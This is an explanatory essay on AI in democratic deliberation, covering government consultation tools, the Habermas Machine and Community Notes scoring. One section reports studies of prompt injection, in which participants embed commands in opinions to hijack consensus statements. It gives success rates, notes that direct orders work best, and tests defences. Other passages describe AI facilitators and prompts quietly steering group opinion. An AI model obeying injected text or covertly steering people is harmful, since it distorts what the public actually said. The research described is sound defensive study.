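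Labels like these don't satisfy the legal duty, because the law does not treat comments as votes. If one engineer points out that an agency miscalculated a rule's cost, the agency has to deal with the error even if 10,000 other people support the rule. Even if a tool correctly labels the engineer's comment "opposes", someone still has to read the argument. Lee also cites Hans van Oostrom, the director of the University of Florida's AI Academic Initiative Center, who says it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. That could be a problem for an agency that has to explain in court why it gave a comment little weight.

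Critics of the Trump administration fear that officials could use AI to deliberately filter out public comments. At a panel in July 2026, the civil-rights lawyer Jonathan Walter pointed to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. A lawsuit revealed that in 2025 they had asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether individual humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to end. As a warning about what could happen next, Walter said they could just as easily have told a model to ignore every comment that mentioned race or gender, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

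Press reports have described SweetREX, a tool meant both to select rules for repeal and to process the comments on repealing them. Combining the two jobs would be risky even if no one intended to bias the results. If the model's instructions describe a rule as unnecessary, it might treat comments defending the rule as irrelevant. These reports of the tool's purpose do not show how any agency has used it.

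In the United States, people who object to a rule can challenge such filtering in court by pointing to a comment that the agency ignored. This works best for detailed arguments, and much less well for thousands of short comments that an agency has merged into a vague theme. In Britain, DSIT's record includes related, unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that someone properly reads and considers every response.

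### Was manual analysis any better?

Officials could steer a consultation long before they had language models. DSIT acknowledges that civil servants had no standard process for analysing responses, and the Transport Department says analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation. The law professor Cary Coglianese told the July panel that contractors in the United States used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories by hand.

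Consultation results could be opaque even before governments used these tools. The Scottish government received 17,058 responses to its draft law on legal recognition of gender, and an outside firm analysed them. Murray Blackburn Mackenzie's *Consulation on GRA reform* (2021) points out that the published analysis gave no overall breakdown of support among the 16,843 responses from individuals. The policy group has a stake in that debate, but readers on either side would have wanted the figure.

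Automated tools can improve on this. They process every response and do not get tired, and CAT records why it created and combined each theme. Scottish officials who used Consult said it stopped individual analysts from projecting "their own preconceived ideas" onto responses. This is plausible for assigning responses to themes. But people's preconceptions still affect which themes are chosen, and one approved list now applies to every response.

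When responses were analysed by hand, some insiders read enough of them to notice an omission. With these tools, fewer insiders may be able to do so. The British government said in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. The Transport Department requires officials to check CAT's themes against a sample of responses, but a formal review of how CAT sorts responses into those themes is optional.

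Cheap automation could help both a government team that wants a particular result and critics who want to check it. Re-sorting 50,000 responses by hand under a new list of themes would once have taken months, so a team had good reason to keep its first list. At £240 a run, the team can try ten lists and keep the one that suits the minister. An outside critic with the same responses could run the same ten lists and publish all the results.

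### What the public thought of Consult

Nesta, a British research foundation, held 18 discussion sessions about Consult with 144 people in May and June 2025. The participants, who were broadly representative of the UK population, watched videos about the tool, discussed its benefits and risks, and voted. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that 60% felt positive about the tool's use and 18% felt negative. Only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, while 34% were not.

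More than three-quarters remained concerned about people manipulating the model, even after hearing how the Incubator planned to prevent it. Some worried that a model from an American company might have a political slant. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% picked human oversight.

These results show qualified support for the tool as Nesta described it to participants. Nesta worked on the project with the Incubator, which reviewed the scripts for accuracy and balance. The description presented policymakers' control over the themes as a way of keeping humans in charge, and many participants found human involvement reassuring. Nobody appears to have asked them whether they would trust a department to choose the themes for criticism of its own policy.

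Nesta advised departments to keep clear records of how they decided on themes, and suggested that the Incubator build this into Consult. The Incubator accepted the recommendations in general, but on record-keeping it said only that officials using the tool would help shape best practice.

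## Language models that write the consensus statement

Sorting responses into themes shows which subjects people raised, but someone still has to write a statement the group can agree on, and language models now do this too. Most groups could accept many different statements but will see only a few, so whoever runs the model has some freedom to choose which one becomes the group's view. A participant may also be able to influence the statement by writing instructions to the model instead of an opinion.

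### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system imitates a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing a text, so the participants never talk to each other.

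Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes an opinion, typically about 65 words long. A language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model then uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 candidates.

The system combines the five predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidate statements in pairs. A statement that would beat every other one head-to-head wins. The rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win. The system runs this simulated election several times to produce a few winners.

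The participants now rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The model uses the critiques, the original opinions and that statement to write revised versions, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

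People therefore vote only on statements that have already won an election based on predicted votes. They can reject a bad statement or ask for changes, but they cannot choose one that the first model did not write or that the second model wrongly predicted they would dislike.

### The 2024 results

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

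The machine's lead is modest, and the people it was compared with were not professional mediators. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters judged them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether they included the minority's view. The machine's bigger advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and a person takes several minutes.

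The critiques made the statements more popular with participants, who preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Another experiment tested whether participants simply preferred whichever statement came later, by including some new statements from a version of the machine that had not been given the critiques. Participants ranked the statements based on critiques higher.

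To check whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line running from disagreement to agreement with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that the machine just repeats the majority's position. But the measure is rough, because a text's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its author agreed. It also shows only how far a statement leans towards each side, so a statement could move towards the minority by becoming vaguer while still omitting the minority's main objection.

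Participants' own views also moved closer together. In one of the three main experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. The movement somewhat favoured majorities, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while minorities grew in 20% to 26%.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. A slant in the model could cause such a shift, so the researchers tested whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side. They found no statistically significant link, but the estimated effect was positive and too imprecise to rule out a moderate influence.

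### Minority opinions in summaries of a thousand

A group of five can read a draft and object to it, but a government that summarises thousands of opinions usually does not ask everyone to approve the result, so the model's first draft matters much more. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025) tested 18 models on this task.

The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated how well one of the summaries represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how well any summary would represent any given opinion. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose model achieved only about 0.20.

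The test of minority views used 1,000 newly collected opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. One definition of a minority covered people who believed their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The other covered opinions that software picked out as unusual in content, such as an argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race.

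| How the study defined a minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People's own belief | Up to 0.08 lower | About 0.02 lower |
| Unusual content | 0.03 lower on average | 0.04 lower on average |

Minority opinions scored lower with all 18 models under the first definition and with most models under the second. Scores run from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale that people used, and the gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 are between a quarter and a third of a point. Randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gaps.

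Some of this gap is reasonable, since a summary for policymakers can leave out that one respondent used AI to help brew kombucha. People who considered themselves a minority often expressed fairly common opinions in hesitant language, and the scoring model may score hesitant writing lower regardless of what the summary contains. The two definitions of a minority also picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. The results are evidence that minority opinions are at a small but consistent disadvantage, but they cannot show how often a summary omits an objection that officials needed to know.

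These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who argue in *Position* that AI should support democratic deliberation on a large scale, still acknowledge that model-written summaries often underrepresent minority views. Such a bias becomes capture only if a government that benefits from it keeps it from being corrected.

### Instructions hidden in an opinion

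A language model receives participants' opinions as text alongside the operator's instructions, so it may follow a command that a participant has written into an opinion. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the British Transport Department is testing its consultation tool against it. Operators cannot prevent it by restricting access, because a public deliberation has to accept text from the public.

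*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. The researchers chose 62 policy questions, each with three to six opinions, and had a model write a consensus statement for each question. They then replaced one opinion with an attack text and had the model write a second statement. A classifier labelled each statement as favouring the policy, opposing it or ambiguous. The researchers counted only cases in which the first statement had matched the balance of the real opinions.

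All three small models tested in the February 2026 revision of the paper were vulnerable. Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, extends the test to seven small models and gives clearer figures.

| Original statement | Attacker's aim | Statements that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Support the policy | 79.2% |
| Opposed | Support the policy | 58% |
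| Ambiguous | Oppose the policy | 49.2% |
| In favour | Oppose the policy | 35.3% |

Every model was easier to manipulate when the original statement was ambiguous, which usually meant that the group was closely divided. A faction also gains most from a favourable statement in these cases. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false experts or invented statistics. This suggests that the attacks worked mostly because the models failed to separate the participants' text from the operator's instructions, and less because the text was persuasive.

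Gudiño-Rosero compared the attack results with British and Northern Irish party manifestos from 2024. With nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they supported the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than those of left-wing parties that mostly favour independence, such as the Scottish National Party. The cause is unclear. The two groups have different policies, so the gap may come from the questions rather than from any political leaning in the models.

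The percentages in the table probably overstate the effect of the hidden instructions, because each attack also removed a real opinion. If a group is split two against two and a supporter's text replaces an opponent's, the split becomes three to one, and an accurate summary should change even without hidden instructions. A fairer comparison would replace the same opinion with an ordinary one on the attacker's side and measure how much more the attack achieves.

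The thesis also tests three defences on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. The first, a detector that deletes suspected attacks, caught 99.3% of attacks and flagged none of the real opinions. In the second, another model reduces each opinion to a position and a short list of reasons, so that the model writing the statement never reads the participant's exact words. The third trains the writing model to count the positions and work out the majority before it writes.

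With no defence, 57.9% of statements were wrong. The detector reduced this to 47.7%, the summaries of opinions to 41.6%, and the training to 20.2%. The detector had removed nearly every attack, so most of the remaining errors must have had another cause. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models are poor at the counting that a majority rule requires. Much of the improvement from training therefore came from teaching the model to count.

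Even with no attack, the defended model gave a different verdict from the original model about 15% of the time. The tests did not include attacks that look like computer code, and attackers can study a published detector to write texts that it misses. Reducing an opinion to a list of reasons can lose or distort part of it. The detector also gives a dishonest operator another excuse for deleting real opinions.

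Training a model to report the majority's position makes it harder to hijack, but the model no longer generates statements meant to be acceptable to both sides. The Habermas Machine gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group, while a strict majority rule can give them none. An operator who adopted this defence would be redefining "consensus" as the majority's position.

All seven models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Stronger models may well ignore such crude orders, but neither study tested any, so these percentages should not be applied to them. Nor did the studies test attackers who keep adjusting a text until it works. In both studies, a model wrote the statement and nobody voted on it afterwards. Members of a small group would probably reject a statement that contradicted most of what they had written, but in a consultation with 50,000 responses,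 few people would be able to tell that it did.

### Steering the text without touching the opinions

The operator writes the model's instructions, so it does not need to smuggle any in. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to add context. It found that Grok's explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and traced the slant to one component of the prompt that X had given the model. It did not show that X intended this. The feature explains single posts and does not write consensus statements, but an instruction to a mediator could have a similar effect, and participants would not see the instruction.

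The choice of model can also bias the statement. The same study found that models from several popular families introduced a directional bias when they drafted or improved texts on contested topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found significant differences between models in how they framed answers to everyday political questions. An operator could therefore try several models and pick the one whose bias suited it, as it could with prompts for a simulated survey, and still truthfully report that an unmodified commercial model had written the statement.

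The operator also writes the question, and its wording can change a model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Replacing one side's politically loaded terms with the other's, while keeping the substance of the question the same, reversed a model's position in 16.9% of cases for downloadable models and 4.2% for closed commercial ones. The study tested the models' own positions, so the effect may well be smaller when they summarize other people's opinions.

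But the question also affects what people write. One question in the virtual citizens' assembly was whether the country should try to reduce its prison population. If the organisers had asked how to make sure serious offenders serve long enough sentences, most people would have written about sentences and enforcement. Someone who wanted fewer prisoners could still have objected to the question, but the model would probably have treated that as an unusual opinion.

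### Why approval is weak evidence

Participants can reject the model's statement, but this protects them only from statements they find unacceptable. Suppose five residents of the town with the disputed bridge would all accept a statement that the crossing should be safe and affordable, which favours repair. They would also all accept one that it should be safe and built to last, which favours replacement. Three of the five would prefer the first. If the model offers only the second, all five approve it, and the council can truthfully announce unanimous support.

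A small change in the instructions can keep a kind of statement out of the vote. If a model writes each candidate statement independently and a share p of its candidates are of a certain kind, the chance that none of 16 candidates is of that kind is (1 − p)^16. When p is 10%, this is about 19%. If the operator's instructions reduce p to 1%, the chance rises to 85%. Even a fair voting rule cannot correct this, because people can vote only for the candidates the model wrote.

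*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It treats the possible statements as a huge, often infinite set that a voting rule can only sample, and looks for rules that would guarantee some influence to a coalition of, say, 30% of participants. In practice, though, the samples would still come from the operator's model and instructions.

An experiment on charitable giving shows that people can be satisfied with a process that has steered them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities, and some groups had an AI facilitator. One version of the facilitator lowered the share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, which changed the actual payout. Participants had no way to know how they would have divided the money without the facilitator. They consistently preferred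 facilitated discussions, even though facilitation did not significantly increase agreement within groups.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) warns that outside observers may be unable to tell a consensus influenced by AI agents from one that people reached alone. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a study that Google DeepMind's ethics committee approved, found no steering of opinion on the policy it tested. But it acknowledges that even a carefully designed neutral AI could subtly and unintentionally shift public opinion, and it calls for open prompts and further audits.

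Open prompts would help most if the operator also released the opinions. Critics could then generate alternative statements and ask participants to compare them with the official one. Tessler and colleagues published their questions and the data they used to train and evaluate the machine, which let Gudiño and colleagues attack the same task. A government would first have to remove personal details, and some respondents might still object.

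### Common ground or hidden conflict

Some critics object to the aim of these systems, not just their faults. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two such critiques, both from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Oleart and Palomo Hernández see the technology as a technical fix that takes the politics out of political disputes. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the 2024 statistics as sound, but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

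In practice, a model writing for broad approval can leave out the divisive part of a question from the start. Almost everyone in the town could accept the sentence "The council should invest in a safe crossing", because it leaves out whether to repair or replace the bridge, and who pays. The governments in Berlin agreed on their climate summary partly by deleting figures in front of the scientists who had prepared them. If a model never writes the divisive part, there may be no deletion for anyone to complain about.

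Gudiño-Rosero raises a similar concern about his own work. He used language models to write collective statements for Swiss political parties and found that these statements covered more of the parties' internal range of views than official communications. But he warns that blending a minority's concerns into one collective voice can hide controversies that voters need to know about. He suggests that future versions list the points on which a party's representatives disagree.

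Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can include a range of opinions, and people may endorse it because it fairly records a "settled disagreement", even if they don't share every position in it. They add that people often have to agree on a text before acting together, as in contracts and peace negotiations. In their surveys, participants said in two-thirds of discussions that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. The researchers accept that private mediation loses some benefits of meeting in person, and say that any real use should be part of a larger process with carefully selected participants.

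Enríquez and colleagues defend AI-assisted deliberation on the condition that the AI helps people reflect, exchange views and combine them without reaching conclusions for them. A model that drafts a statement for people to criticise and rewrite can meet this condition, but one that writes the only summary of a national consultation probably cannot. They also warn that people may prefer simplicity and agreement to productive disagreement. If so, the 56% preference shows that people liked the machine's statements, but it is weaker evidence that the statements served democracy.

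In the 2024 experiment where unanimity rose to 38.6%, more than 60% of groups still finished without all their members on the same side of the question. Participants could therefore endorse a common statement while disagreeing about the policy itself. A statement that describes this disagreement is useful to a council, but if the council quotes only the level of endorsement, it makes a divided group look united.

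The operator could reduce this risk by publishing how people split on the original question next to the statement, along with the alternatives that came close to winning. Another approach is to avoid writing a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's short comments. Its software groups people who vote alike, which produces a map of where a population disagrees. A council would still have to write its own policy from this map, but readers could compare the two.

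## The rule that rewards agreement across opposing sides

Community Notes, the correction system on X, lets many people write competing corrections, called notes, instead of having a single author write a statement for everyone. X shows a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This rule stops a majority from publishing whatever it likes, but it also lets either side block a correction, even when that side is in the minority.

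### From a proposed note to a displayed one

X, then called Twitter, began Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works now. People can join if they have been active on X for six months, have a verified phone number and have kept to X's rules. They start by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A contributor's rating score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not. Contributors can write notes once their score reaches five.

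At first only contributors can see a new note. X's software can give the note a verdict after five ratings, and ignores ratings from anyone who has rated fewer than ten notes. A note with a high enough score becomes visible to everyone under the post. One with a very low score is labeled "not helpful", and the rest stay hidden with the label "needs more ratings".

The pilot used a supermajority rule. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, recall in the interview *The Making of Community Notes* that a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large enough group of like-minded raters could reach that figure without any support from the other side. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards agreement across opposing sides.

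### How the score works

A bridging algorithm has to know who usually disagrees with whom. X does not ask raters about their politics. Its software infers their viewpoints from their past ratings, using a model that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note score + (rater position × note position)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global average is the baseline for all ratings, and leniency is how generous a rater tends to be. The rater position is a number that represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note position is a number that represents the viewpoint the note appeals to. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note score is the part of a note's support that these positions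 do not explain.

The software finds all these numbers together by regularised least squares. It picks the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty for large values, which stops a handful of ratings from producing an extreme result. X displays a note if its score is above a threshold, typically 0.40, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026) by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, some of whom work on the system at X.

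For example, suppose there is no penalty, the global average and every rater's leniency are both 0.17, and each rater's position is either +0.8 or −0.8. If everyone rates a note helpful, the note's position is 0 and its score is 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66, which passes.

Now suppose everyone at +0.8 rates a note helpful and everyone at −0.8 rates it not helpful. The model fits both groups exactly if:

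0.34 + note score + 0.8 × note position = 1

0.34 + note score − 0.8 × note position = 0

Adding the two equations and halving gives 0.34 + note score = 0.5, so the note score is 0.16, which fails. The number of raters on each side doesn't change the score, because the same two values fit every rating. If the +0.8 side supplies 90% of the ratings, the score is still 0.16, although the note would have passed the pilot's 84% rule.

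Most notes get partial support from each side. If a share p of one side and a share q of the other rate a note helpful, and everyone else rates it not helpful, its score in this example is (p + q)/2 − 0.34. A note that one side supports unanimously needs support from more than 48% of the other side to be shown. If the other side makes up a tenth of the raters, slightly more than half of its members, or about 5% of all raters, can keep the note hidden by rating it not helpful.

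When only one side rates a note, the model could not separate a widely helpful note from a partisan one without the penalty. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for note scores and 0.03 for positions. Because the penalty on a high score is five times the penalty on an equally large position, the model attributes most one-sided approval to the note's position. If ten raters at +0.8 all rate a note helpful and nobody else rates it, its score is about 0.16. The other side can therefore keep a note hidden by not rating it.

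The full system has other parts, including separate models for some topics and groups of users, and defences against people who coordinate their ratings. It also requires a note's position to be within 0.5 of zero, so the partisan note in the example, at 0.625, would fail that test too.

### What counts as a side

Pol.is, which sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote on each other's comments, uses a different measure called group-informed consensus. For each group, it calculates a smoothed agreement rate, (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplies the rates together. The smoothing prevents a group with only one or two votes from counting as unanimous.

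Suppose the two opinion groups in the town with the disputed bridge are the residents of each bank, and everyone who did not approve an option voted against it. Replacement had the support of 58 of the 60 northerners and 12 of the 40 southerners, so it scores 59/62 × 13/42 = 0.29. Repair had the support of 39 northerners and 28 southerners, so it scores 40/62 × 29/42 = 0.45. Repair ranks higher, although three fewer residents supported it.

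If the banks had positions of +0.8 and −0.8 in the simplified Community Notes model, replacement would score 0.29 and repair 0.335. Neither would appear, because both scores are below the required 0.40. Pol.is ranks the available comments, so it can always identify the one with the broadest support, while Community Notes requires a fixed minimum score that every note on a post may fail to reach.

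The two systems also define sides differently. Pol.is forms new groups for each conversation and can form more than two. If it put the 12 southerners who reject repair into a third group, the score for repair would drop from 0.45 to 0.04 without anyone changing their vote, because that group's smoothed rate is only 1/14. A small faction therefore gains a lot of power if the software treats it as a separate group.

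Community Notes instead places each rater on a single line, using their ratings on every subject. Someone's ratings of notes about immigration can therefore affect which side the system puts them on when they rate a note about vaccines. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared these positions with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries and found that the line captured the main political divide in every country.

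One line may not be enough to describe how raters disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions of ratings not used in the fitting. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, but they had no direct measure of raters' trust. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

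Adding the second line to the model would not by itself get these notes published, because they scored low in both versions. X would have to decide what kind of agreement to require, a choice Andreou and Sirivianos leave open. If notes had to win agreement along both lines, people who distrust institutions would also gain a veto. If agreement along either line were enough, X could publish notes that one political side rejects.

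Under either definition, the sides consist only of people who choose to rate notes. The most active 1% of raters supply 23% of the ratings and the most active 10% supply 61.5%, so agreement across sides on Community Notes is not necessarily agreement across the public.

### Accuracy and sources

The rule measures agreement and does not check whether a note is true. Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argues that people who disagree strongly tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. This is plausible, although opposing sides can also share a mistake.

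Much of the direct evidence on accuracy is old. A 2022 study by Saeed and colleagues, cited in Mohammadi and colleagues' review, found that contributors' judgements often matched those of professional fact-checkers, but the system was then in its early years and is now far larger.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports a newer test, in which ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from before the rule change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.155). The test covered proposed notes in general, so it also provides little evidence about the quality of the few that X displays.

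The same study found that raters split less neatly into two opposing camps after the change, even though a larger share of their interactions was negative. The rule may have encouraged people to judge notes more independently of their authors' politics. But the number of contributors was also growing, and the study could not separate the rule's effect from that of other changes.

Contributors usually cite sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links in 96.2% of notes with enough ratings to be scored. At least 25.9% of notes cited news outlets, 17.4% cited other posts on X, 8.9% cited Wikipedia and only 3.5% cited professional fact-checkers. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), Solovev and Pröllochs found that notes with an external link had 2.33 times higher odds of being rated helpful. Raters were less likely to find a note helpful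 if it cited a highly biased source, whichever side the source favoured.

*Trust the crowd* (2026), an experiment using claims about homelessness, found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in false claims as much as expert ones did.

### Effect on sharing

A note displayed on a post reduces the post's later spread by an estimated 61.2% on average, according to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the reposts of 237,180 posts.

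Notes reduce a post's spread much less over its whole life than after they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Notes cut reposts by 46.1% after they appeared but by only 11.6% overall, which implies that about three-quarters of the expected reposts happened before the note appeared. Views fell by 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall.

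The delay has probably shortened since then. Mohammadi and colleagues put the average at 26 hours over the first four years. In early 2025, half of the displayed notes appeared within about 15 hours of the original post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. That is still slow on a platform where a post typically gets half its reposts within about six hours.

The 2024 study *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system had reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that notes came too late. This is consistent with the newer results. A note can sharply reduce the spread of the post it corrects, but total engagement with misleading posts may hardly change if few of them get notes and most notes arrive late.

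Corrections do not seem to make users more careful either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in how much misleading content users posted after being corrected. The quarter of accounts with the worst records of misleading content posted 8.3% more of it.

### Most notes never reach a verdict

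By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and the other 88.1% had no verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of helpful notes was declining and that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs, so a low success rate may drive contributors away.

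A low rate is not a fault in itself. Baxter points out that many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, and some only argue that a post needs no correction. Several contributors may also write notes on the same post, which needs only one. But Mohammadi and colleagues report that even among posts with at least one proposed note, only 13.55% ever displayed one.

Some notes fail because too few people rate them. Notes in Greek script have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the publication rate for Greek notes at 11.68%. Recruiting more Greek raters would probably get more of these notes published.

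More raters may not help when people disagree about the subject. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same periods.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, since almost nobody defends scammers. X displayed notes on about 3% of the posts by its owner, Elon Musk, that had proposed notes, and on less than 0.1% of such posts by Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. The rule can therefore keep notes off posts by divisive accounts on both sides.

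The problem continued in the 2026 midterm elections. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, looked at posts on X that made false claims about the elections. In October, 93.1% of those posts carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Thirteen had one, which implies a sample of just under 190 posts.

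NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result. It sells its credibility ratings and its data on false claims to technology companies and advertisers, who have less reason to buy them if volunteers can do the same job for free. It also chose the posts, so 93.1% is not an estimate for all election falsehoods on X. But anyone can check whether a post carries a note, and the figure is consistent with the low rates that academic researchers have found for election notes. The figure does not show why the notes were missing, and in some cases perhaps nobody had written one.

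In an article on the 2024 election, Fortune (2024) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts. On 209 of them (74%), contributors had written accurate notes that X did not display.

### The Los Angeles vote count

A case from June 2026 shows how this can happen even when the facts are easy to check. After the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that none were for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to a delay in an automated news feed. The feed added votes for one group of candidates 60 seconds before it added those for Pratt's group, and someone took a screenshot in between.

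Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The county had published the results, and the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, examined the records and called the claim false. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, but X displayed none of them.

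NoteTracker, a tool that separates notes with too few ratings from those on which raters are deadlocked, classified nearly all of the notes as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can act as a veto on a basic fact-check.

Her data do not show how each side rated each note, so the party-line split is an inference. Raters may have rejected some notes for bad wording, or divided their attention among several notes on the same post. But these explanations can hardly explain why all 51 failed. The model would produce this deadlock if most raters on one side believed the rumour or distrusted the official count.

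The rule also blocked false notes. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the rumour was true, and X displayed none of them either. People who believed the rumour could not have turned it into an official-looking correction just by being the majority, whereas the pilot's rule would have let them do so if they had supplied 84% of the ratings.

DiResta later built software that uses AI to draft notes about the midterms. She approves each note before other users rate it. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she reports that raters may not publish a correction even if it is accurate and neutrally worded, and that on intensely partisan subjects even well-supported ones often do not appear.

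### Existing division as the yardstick

Community Notes measures agreement against the divisions that already exist among its raters. If those divisions shift, the verdict on a fact can change even though the evidence hasn't. Suppose 90% of raters on each side would accept a note that gives the official vote count. In the simplified model, the note scores 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56 and appears. Then prominent people on one side start saying the count is fraudulent. Support for the note falls to 30% on that side and rises to 100% on the other. Its score drops to 0.65 − 0.34 = 0.31, and it disappears.

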